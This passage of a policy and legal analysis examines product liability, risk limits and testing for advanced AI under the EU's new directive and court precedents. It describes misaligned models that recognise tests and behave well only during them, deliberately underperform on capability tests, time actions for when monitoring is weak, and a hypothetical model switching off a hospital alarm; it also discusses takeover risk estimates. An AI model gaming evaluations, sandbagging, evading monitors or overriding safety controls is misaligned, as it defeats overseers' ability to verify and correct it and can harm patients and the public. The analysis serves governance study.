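Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person normally has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. But if this is excessively difficult for technical reasons, the court must presume what the person has shown to be likely. The recitals add that someone suing over an AI system doesn't have to explain its specific characteristics to show that proof is too difficult. Once a claim is plausible, the developer must also disclose relevant evidence, which could include transcripts of its alignment tests.

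Following the Code is not a defence. The Directive exempts a manufacturer if legal requirements caused the defect, but the Code does not require anyone to build a misaligned model. A frank system card also gives little protection, because according to the recitals a manufacturer cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects".

The development-risk defence is the developer's best chance of avoiding liability, and the closest product liability law comes to the sufficiency argument. Under this defence, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect.

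In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the European Court of Justice interpreted the same defence in the 1985 directive. Britain's version referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the Commission complained that this turned strict liability into negligence. The Court held that the producer must show that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time would not have revealed the defect, regardless of industry practice or what the producer itself knew. Britain still won because the Commission had not shown that British courts would read the law differently.

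The tug owner's excuse would therefore fail under this defence if published science showed the danger, even if no tug had carried a radio. The Court's adviser in the case, Advocate General Tesauro, thought that a single dissenting scientist could be enough to make a risk foreseeable. But he would not have expected a European manufacturer to know of a study published only in a local journal in Manchuria. In *A & Others v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English judge compared such a study to unpublished research that a company keeps in its own laboratory.

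On that view, a developer isn't expected to know about a rival's secret alignment test. The rival's own position is less clear, but if its test reveals a defect, a court would probably find that the knowledge was accessible to at least that company. It would be odd to let a company hide the test and then claim that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The new Directive also changes the date that matters. Under the old one, only knowledge from before the product's release counted. The new defence adds the period in which the manufacturer controls the product, which lasts as long as it can supply updates. Suppose a developer releases a model in January, a university publishes a better alignment test in March, and the model injures someone in June. The article joins the release and the period of control with "or", so the developer could argue that only the knowledge of January counts. The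 recital on the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that the developer should have run the new test on its model.

### How a country can drop the defence

Member states don't have to offer this defence. A country that already makes manufacturers pay for undiscoverable defects may keep its rule if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive, only Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence entirely, according to *The Consumer Protection Act 1987*, a commentary on the British statute.

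A country can also introduce a new exclusion, but only for specific categories of products and only if it is proportionate and serves a public interest, such as public security or public health. The country must notify the Commission and then wait six months or until the Commission gives a non-binding opinion, whichever comes first. The most capable AI models could plausibly be such a category. If a country introduced this exclusion for them, injured people would only have to show that a model was defective and had harmed them, and there would be no dispute over whether anyone could have discovered the defect.

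### The asbestos ruling

New Jersey's highest court rejected the defence in 1982. Workers had breathed asbestos dust, some since the 1930s, and later developed lung disease and cancer. The manufacturers had sold asbestos without a warning and said nobody could have known of the danger to these workers at the time. The workers disputed this, but the court assumed it was true in order to decide whether it would excuse the manufacturers.

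In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville Products Corp.* (1982), the New Jersey Supreme Court held that asbestos manufacturers could not avoid strict liability by showing that the danger was undiscoverable when they sold the product. It reasoned that strict liability depends on whether the product was safe, and asbestos was unsafe regardless of what scientists knew. When the manufacturers objected that they could not have warned of an unknowable danger, the court replied that "we are not requiring defendants to have done something that is impossible"; it was requiring them to compensate the people their product had injured.

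Step 3 of the sufficiency argument relies on the idea that the law cannot demand the impossible. Liability after harm avoids this objection because a developer that can't verify its model's alignment can still pay for the damage the model does.

The court also thought that manufacturers have some control over the state of the art, because it depends partly on how much they spend on safety research. If they have to pay for harm from dangers they failed to discover, they have a reason to look harder. This applies especially to AI developers, which do much of the alignment research themselves. The court also wanted to spare juries expert speculation about what science could have found in a given year.

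Many scholars criticised *Beshada*, and two years later, in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), the New Jersey Supreme Court restricted it to "the circumstances giving rise to its holding". Carol Ann Feldman's teeth had turned grey because her father, a doctor, gave her an antibiotic when she was a small child. The court said a manufacturer would normally have to warn only of dangers it knew about or should have known about, since a warning of an unknowable danger "warns one of nothing".

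*Feldman* is still fairly strict. The manufacturer has to prove that the information was not reasonably available, and the court judges it by what an expert in the field would have known. The manufacturer also can't wait for conclusive studies, because complaints from a substantial number of doctors or patients may be enough to require a warning. *In re Asbestos Litigation* (1986), from the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, confirmed that *Beshada* still applied to asbestos manufacturers, so state law denied them the state-of-the-art defence.

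### A known risk that nobody can test for

Misalignment doesn't fit neatly into either category. The risk is known, because researchers and developers have written about it for years. But if the hypothetical model Heron behaves well in every test and recognises many of them as tests, there may be no available method for detecting that this particular model is misaligned.

The English blood case raised the same problem. About one in 100 bags of donated blood carried hepatitis C. Doctors knew that some blood was infected but, for much of the period, could not screen individual bags. A group of 114 infected patients sued. The blood authority argued that the defence should protect a producer that could not find the defect in the product it supplied, while the patients argued that it covers only dangers nobody knows about.

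Mr Justice Burton ruled for the patients. CMS's *The Hepatitis C case* explains that he held the defence unavailable because the risk was known, even if nobody could detect it in individual bags. Once the risk was known, a producer supplied the product at its own risk, according to Mondaq's *Hepatitis C Judgment*.

The history of the 1985 directive supports this reading. The Commission's first proposal made producers liable even for defects that nobody could have known about, and industry fought for an exemption for those defects. A producer that knows of a risk can also insure against it or decide not to sell. Germany's Federal Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 1995, after a mineral water bottle exploded because of a hairline crack that seven inspections had missed. The risk of such bottles exploding had long been known, so the court held the manufacturer liable.

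Courts elsewhere have disagreed. In 1999, an Amsterdam court accepted the defence for blood from a donor who had caught HIV too recently for any test to detect it. An Australian court did the same in 2000 for oysters carrying hepatitis A, although the Australian statute refers more clearly to the defect in the particular goods. The wording of the 1985 directive also gives this view some support, because it refers to discovering "the existence of the defect", not the risk of one. The Court of Justice does not appear to have settled the question, and the English ruling does not bind courts in the EU.

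Even under the English ruling, a developer could reasonably argue that "AI models may be misaligned" is too general a piece of knowledge to rule out the defence. Everybody knows that a new drug may have undiscovered side effects. If that knowledge ruled out the defence, no drug company could ever use it, and the clause would be nearly useless. In the English case, doctors knew which virus was in the blood and roughly how often it occurred, whereas nobody knows what share of advanced models would try to escape human control.

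This argument works only if the harm was unfamiliar. Suppose a hospital uses Heron to manage equipment, Heron switches off an alarm that is blocking its task, and a patient dies. Developers' system cards describe earlier models that tried to get around restrictions, so this harm is much closer to an exploding bottle than to an unknown side effect. The developer's case would be far stronger if Heron had killed the patient through a kind of behaviour that no researcher had described.

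The table compares how the different approaches would treat the two cases, assuming that no test could have revealed either problem in Heron.

| Approach | Heron gets around a restriction, as earlier models did | Heron does something nobody had described |
|---|---|---|
| English blood ruling | No defence | Defence available |
| Dutch and Australian rulings | Defence available | Defence available |
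| *Beshada*, if it applied to AI | No defence for failing to warn | No defence for failing to warn |
| *Feldman* | Developer had to warn | No duty to warn |

One recital of the new Directive goes further than the English ruling. Under it, a manufacturer that designs a product to be able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable when that behaviour hurts someone. Someone harmed by Heron would certainly quote this recital, but it explains when a product is defective, and a recital cannot remove a defence that the articles grant.

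The English reading seems better for misalignment. The blood authority lost even though it had to supply hospitals and could not simply withdraw its product. A developer, by contrast, chooses when to release a model. If it releases one knowing that it can't test for a documented danger, it is hard to see why the injured person should bear the loss.

### What damages cannot do

One advantage of liability over the Code is that nobody has to decide in advance whether a model's risk is acceptable, because a court deals with harm that has already happened. A developer that expects to pay for that harm has a reason to do more than its regulator requires.

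But the new Directive lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data. It excludes property they use only for work and data they use for work. Companies cannot claim under it, so Hugging Face could not have used it to recover the cost of the July 2026 attack. They have to rely on national law, which usually requires them to prove fault. Kierans and colleagues note that the EU proposed a separate directive on fault-based liability for AI but abandoned it in early 2025.

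The bigger problem is that a catastrophe could cost more than any developer owns. Suppose a safeguard costs €200 million and reduces the chance of a €1 trillion disaster by one in 1,000. It prevents €1 billion of harm on average, so it is well worth buying. But a developer with €50 billion in assets can't lose more than that, however large the damages. The safeguard therefore saves the developer only €50 million on average, and a company that cared only about its own losses would not buy it.

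The Directive forbids member states to cap a manufacturer's liability, but this doesn't help victims once the manufacturer is bankrupt. Member states may then pay victims from a compensation scheme, preferably without using public money. In the United States, by contrast, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues point out that such a cap can get money to victims quickly but does not limit the harm itself.

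Compulsory insurance could restore some of the developer's incentive to improve safety, because a safer model would cost less to insure. But the insurer would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe is, and if the model recognises when it is being tested, the insurer would have little more evidence than the developer or the AI Office.

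## Proposed risk limits for advanced AI and the problem of measurement

Like an insurer, a regulator that wants to forbid excessively risky models in advance has the difficult task of estimating how likely a catastrophe is. Several groups of researchers have nonetheless proposed a risk limit, and the head of a leading developer did so in November 2026. The limit would apply on top of the best-effort duty, as HSE's figures do in Britain, so a regulator could refuse a model even if its developer had used every available method.

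### Who would set the limit

In 2024, the AI governance researchers Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung distinguished risk thresholds from capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a model's developer must add safeguards or stop. A risk threshold specifies how much risk is too much, for example by capping how far a model may raise the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. They considered risk thresholds more principled but harder to evaluate reliably. They advised companies to set risk thresholds first, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. They thought regulators should ultimately define the risk thresholds.

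Governments initially left companies to set their own risk limits. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 developers promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the resulting thresholds as largely qualitative and gives the example of "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon. That phrase identifies the right danger but is too imprecise to enforce consistently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that many developers consider only marginal risk, the increase over some baseline, and choose different baselines. In a survey that Tech Policy Press describes, AI experts rated thresholds for intolerable risk among the best measures available, but commented that the thresholds may work only if legitimate third parties set them.

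*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) proposes a common minimum for all companies, based on expected harm. For each way of misusing a model, expected harm is the number of attempts per year multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. Suppose criminals attempt one kind of cyberattack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 3%, expected harm rises to $90 million, and the method attributes the $70 million increase to the model. The method also adjusts for how the developer releases the model, because downloadable models are easier to misuse than those available only to vetted customers.

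The values in their cyber calculation are illustrations of their own, and they found too little evidence to give any figure for biological weapons. They do not apply the formula to loss of control. It would be harder to use there because nobody knows how many attempts a misaligned model would make, whereas police and insurers have some idea how often criminals attack computer networks.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority set an acceptable probability of failure and the conditions in which it applies. A statistical test would then show whether a system stays below that limit. This separates the political decision about how much risk to accept from the engineering task of measuring it. Aviation already works roughly this way, with a maximum of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic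 braking system for cars.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that the US government might require each company to keep existential risk, which includes human extinction and permanent disempowerment, below 1% per month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk for a coming period, and a weighted average of their estimates would determine whether the company was under the cap.

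The 1% threshold comes from an example and is not meant to be a safe level. In the example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and regulation cuts this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies that each ran an independent 1% risk every month would reach a combined 40% in about 17 months. Lifland and colleagues call the threshold "enormously high" and compare it with the aviation figure. They derive it from what the United States could achieve alone, much as EPA derived its vinyl chloride standard from what technology could achieve. The court in the vinyl chloride case would have asked first whether a 40% chance of takeover was acceptable.

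Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a qualitative risk limit rather than a numerical one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, outlines five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole industry. Government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models for dangers including loss of control. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), the government could then block a release, or even an internal training run, that would "present an unacceptable risk to the public". Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials do not make them arbitrarily or in secret.

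For the fifth principle, Amodei favours capability thresholds enforced by a qualified agency, which would block any model that crosses a threshold without matching safety and security. The newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this combination "something close to a license to train". The proposal would go further than the ban New York's legislature passed in 2025, which covered only deployment. But "unacceptable" is no more precise than New York's "unreasonable", and the agency would have to define it.

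Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI published an essay that also called for shared limits on capability, to be raised only as safeguards are proven. Parekh points out that they proposed no government role or enforcement.

| Proposal | Limit | Who sets it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung | Maximum risk of a given harm | Companies now, regulators eventually | Mainly capability tests |
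| Anterola and colleagues | Expected yearly harm from misuse | A common minimum; no body yet to impose it | Independent auditors |
| Levy and Perl | Maximum probability of failure | Public authority | Statistical test |
| Lifland and colleagues | For example, 1% existential risk per company per month | US government | Independent assessors |
| Amodei | "Unacceptable risk" and capability thresholds | Legislation and a public agency | Agencies or licensed testers |

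### How many tests a limit would take

All these limits, except those on capability alone, require someone to find out how likely a rare failure is. If a model fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on p, a tester works out how high p could be before a perfect record became less than 5% likely:

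(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this gives p ≈ 3/n. After 300 tests without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100. To show it is below 1 in a million, the tester needs about 3 million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests in total.

OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks to test GPT-6 Astra. Even if Astra had drawn no flags, the test would only have shown that the rate was below about 1 in 18,000. Showing a rate below 1 in a million would take about 3 million tests without a flag. A large developer can afford that many short conversations, but 3 million long projects at $100 each would cost $300 million. Even a rate of 1 in a million may be far too high, because a model that carries out a billion tasks a year would fail about 1,000 times.

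Developers could overcome all these problems with enough money and cheaper computing, but more money would not fix the sampling. The formula assumes that the tests are a random sample of the situations the model will meet in use, and Levy and Perl acknowledge that the reliability of statistical verification depends on how testers choose their samples. Their method also treats failures as random accidents, not as the work of an adversary. Current models often recognise tests, and a misaligned model could use this to behave well only during tests.

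A model that recognises every test could misbehave in one of every 1,000 real tasks but never in a test. After 3 million tests, the formula would give an upper bound of 1 in a million, which is 1,000 times too low. Another 30 million tests would lower the bound to 1 in 11 million, but the model would still misbehave in one of every 1,000 real tasks.

If the model recognises only 90% of the tests, they will show about 1 in 10,000 instead. Testers could correct for that if they knew which tests it had recognised, but models do not always reveal this in their reasoning. The model may also misbehave only in a rare situation, such as having unguarded access to its own weights, that testers cannot stage convincingly.

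### How nuclear engineers estimate rare accidents

Reactor core meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency directly, so they break a possible accident into steps and use data on each component to estimate it. For example, a plant might lose power from the grid once in ten years and have two backup generators, each of which fails to start once in 100 attempts. If the generators fail independently, the plant loses all power about once in 100,000 years (0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 per year).

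The weak point is the assumption that the generators fail independently. If 5% of each generator's failures have a cause that disables both, the estimate rises to about once in 17,000 years. In 2011, the tsunami at Fukushima flooded nearly all of the plant's backup generators at once. Engineers can include floods in their calculations, but only if they think of them and have some idea how often they happen.

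Engineers can look up the failure rate of a generator, but an AI model has no comparable parts. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, contrasts AI companies' frameworks with the deep understanding of mechanisms needed to run a nuclear plant legally. It says the frameworks fail in places to meet basic standards of risk management.

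The safeguards around a model are somewhat more like generators, since a developer can measure how often a monitoring system misses a forbidden action. But unlike a generator failure, a misaligned model's action might be deliberately timed for when both the monitoring and the isolation are weak. Multiplying their separate failure rates would then understate the danger.

### Treating missing evidence as failure

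A regulator could refuse any potentially catastrophic model unless its developer shows that the risk is below the limit. The developer would normally do this in a safety case, which an independent third party typically reviews, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024).

This rule would have the same effect on the hypothetical model Heron as the strict framework, and Heron's developer would have to rely on safeguards. A much weaker model would pass because it could do little damage.

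Developers will object that such a rule amounts to a ban on the most capable models, and at present they are probably right. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) questions Amodei's premise that good management and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. If these critics are right, the wait for evidence could be long.

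However, a risk limit does little if a model can pass whenever evidence is missing. A new drug stays off the market until trials support it, and few people would call that a ban on medicine. Similarly, more than 120,000 people have signed a statement calling for a ban on AI that far exceeds human abilities until it is controllable and has public support, according to the Future of Life Institute.

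The comparison with drugs is limited because a drug company knows what kind of trial it has to run, while nobody can yet say what evidence of alignment would satisfy a regulator. Legislators who choose this rule should therefore state openly that it may keep some models off the market indefinitely. The court in the vinyl chloride case was unwilling to read such a drastic result into vague wording.

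A national rule also does not bind developers abroad. Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Lifland and colleagues estimate that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. On that estimate, a strict American limit could provide a useful year, but not the many years that they think alignment requires.

### Relying on structured expert judgement

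If nobody can measure the risk, a regulator can ask experts to estimate it under a fixed procedure. In one common version, experts estimate the risk separately, discuss their reasons, and then estimate again in private before an organiser combines the results. Anterola and colleagues want to replace their illustrative figures with estimates like these.

The result can depend heavily on how the government combines assessors' estimates. Suppose three assessors put a company's monthly risk at 0.1%, 0.5% and 6%. Their simple average is 2.2%, so the company exceeds a 1% cap. If the government instead gives the most pessimistic assessor a weight of 10% and the other two 45% each, the average is 0.87% and the company may continue.

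An organiser combining weather forecasts can weight each forecaster by past accuracy, but nobody has a track record of predicting AI catastrophes. The regulator could score assessors on questions that will be answered sooner, such as whether a model will escape from its next test environment, but skill at those may not carry over to predicting catastrophes.

Lifland and colleagues expect companies to pressure assessors and warn that a government could use subjective estimates to punish a company it dislikes. Still, independent assessors who examine every company are better placed than a developer judging itself. They may be able to tell which of two companies is more dangerous even if their percentages mean little.

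### Limiting capability or access

A regulator that does not know whether a model is aligned can still reduce risk by limiting what the model is able to do, or who may use it and for what purposes.

Lifland and colleagues suggest that, for AI research, companies might use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. This would delay when a misaligned model could sabotage that research or shape its successor. Auditors can check a date much more easily than an intention, although they would still have to decide what counts as AI research. Amodei proposes a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and Anthropic has begun with a 14-day wait.

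Other limits concern users. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that developers' frameworks set out what a company must do as its models become more capable, but include little about who may obtain those capabilities. It proposes tiers of access that could use the frameworks' thresholds.

These limits are more practical than a cap on the probability of misalignment, because testers have better ways to measure what a model can do. If they suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose, they can train it further on the task and see whether its score jumps. But deciding how much capability is too much for a model with unverified alignment still requires a judgement about risk. The limits also restrict useful work, since a model that can repair security flaws can usually exploit them. And they have to cover a developer's own use, because the model that broke into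 Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased.

### Granting short, renewable permission

A regulator could also license a model for three months at a time. None of the proposals above sets out such a system in full, though the monthly risk cap comes close. When a licence expired, the developer would have to justify continuing, whereas under Article 93 of the AI Act the Commission has to justify intervening. The regulator could require a better alignment test at the next renewal.

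This would work well for failures that people notice and can repair, but less well for a rare catastrophe. By the 3/n rule, a regulator would need 3,000 quarters without one, or 750 years, to show that the chance was below 1 in 1,000 per quarter. Small risks also accumulate. If a developer ran a 1% risk every month, the risk over a year would be about 11%. The regulator would therefore need to cap the total risk as well as the risk in each period. It also could not take back a model that people had already downloaded.

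### The case for a rising best-effort duty

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises a problem for any risk assessment that combines probability with severity. If a model might cause human extinction, the severity looks infinite, so even a negligible probability seems to make the risk unacceptable. The paper offers the British ALARP principle as a solution, because it lets a developer proceed once measures to reduce the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to their benefit.

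A limit can avoid that problem by capping the probability of an accident of a given size, as HSE did for accidents that kill 50 or more people. A harder objection to answer is that a limit nobody can measure encourages companies to invent numbers. If the law requires a risk below 1 in a million, companies will find a calculation that gives a figure below that. Officials may then stop asking what the figure is based on, and a court may treat it as evidence of safety. xAI's threshold for dishonesty was measurable but still had little to do with the danger.

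A best-effort duty does not need such a figure. The regulator can check whether a developer isolated its model, used the latest tests and looked for signs of deception inside the model. It can then expect more the following year. British experience gives this view some support, because HSE's limits on risk rarely affect what employers must do.

But those limits rarely matter because most British employers' risks are far below them, and nobody knows whether AI developers' risks are. The British duty also requires measurement, because somebody has to estimate how much risk a safeguard removes to decide whether its cost is grossly disproportionate. For misalignment, that estimate is as uncertain as the one a limit would need.

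The objection about invented numbers applies most strongly to a cap on the probability that a model is misaligned. It applies less to limits on what a model can do, or on how often it gets past its safeguards when testers tell it to try, because testers can at least count the results. A legislature could set these limits now and cover alignment with a best-effort duty, although a model could still deliberately underperform in the tests.
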